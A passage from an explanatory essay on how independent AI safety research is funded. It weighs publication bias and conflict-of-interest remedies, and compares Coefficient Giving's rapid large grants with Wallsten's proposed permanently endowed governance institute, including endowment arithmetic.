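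Readers also can't tell from published criticism how much went unpublished. Suppose a company supports 100 studies, 40 find a fault in its model, and the researchers leave half of those 40 unpublished. The company could still cite the other 20 as proof of its openness. A better check would be to register each supported experiment before it starts and count how many of the unfavourable results are published.

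Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want stronger disclosure, which is clearly needed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that one article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed company affiliations. Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure too weak and favour severely limiting financial relationships between academics and companies. This would seriously hamper safety research, because companies control access to the closed models that people most need to examine. Abdalla and Abdalla recognise this difficulty and would use legislation to force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Until a government does that, separate funding for salaries is probably the most practical protection, because researchers who lose API credits after publishing a critical paper would still have an income.

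### Quick results or permanent institutions

Funders who agree that outside research is valuable may still disagree about how long a research group needs to last. The Frontier Model Forum prioritised speed when it reserved the remaining money in the AI Safety Fund for narrow projects on urgent problems. Coefficient Giving makes a fuller case for urgency, arguing that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) may arrive within a few years and that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years. This argument appears in a post by the head of the funder's AI and biosecurity grantmaking, a role that the staff profile *Emily Oehlsen* lists as Oehlsen's.

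Coefficient Giving has acted on this view. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It has encouraged grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. Only 12 days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for his institute, which will draw mathematicians into AI safety.

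Wallsten proposes a much slower approach, a permanent institute for AI governance research with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and an endowment that donors could never take back. His model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers and their associates took about 15 years to develop the main concepts of nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. He thinks short grants and government bodies are too fragile for work that takes this long.

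Wallsten's evidence is stronger for the US AI Safety Institute, which lost its original mission within 18 months, than for its British counterpart. He says the British institute suffered a similar fate when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Five months later, however, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside safety research.

Permanence also has costs that Wallsten himself describes. Long-lived public institutions can become almost impossible to reform, and founders write their preferences into an organisation's rules before they step back. An endowment therefore protects researchers more from a donor's later demands than from the donor's original ideas.

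The financial trade-off depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, funding Wallsten's budget would take $300 million, less than the $352 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and security in August 2026 alone. Endowing the Berkeley laboratory's compute at its current budget would take another $22 million. But after three years, the $300 million endowment would have spent only $36 million on research. Someone who expects the crucial decisions within those three years would see the other $264 million as wasted, while someone who expects to need independent scrutiny in 2045 would favour an endowment because it keeps that money invested to fund later work.

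In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Coefficient Giving makes decisions quickly, but it also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and says most of its work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive. FAR.AI wants programmes that last beyond a single funding cycle, but it also aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028.

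A funder that is unsure about the timing could give an institution a fixed sum to spend over ten years. Ignoring investment returns, $300 million would provide $30 million a year, two and a half times Wallsten's budget. Staff would know from the start when the money would run out and would have years to find another funder.
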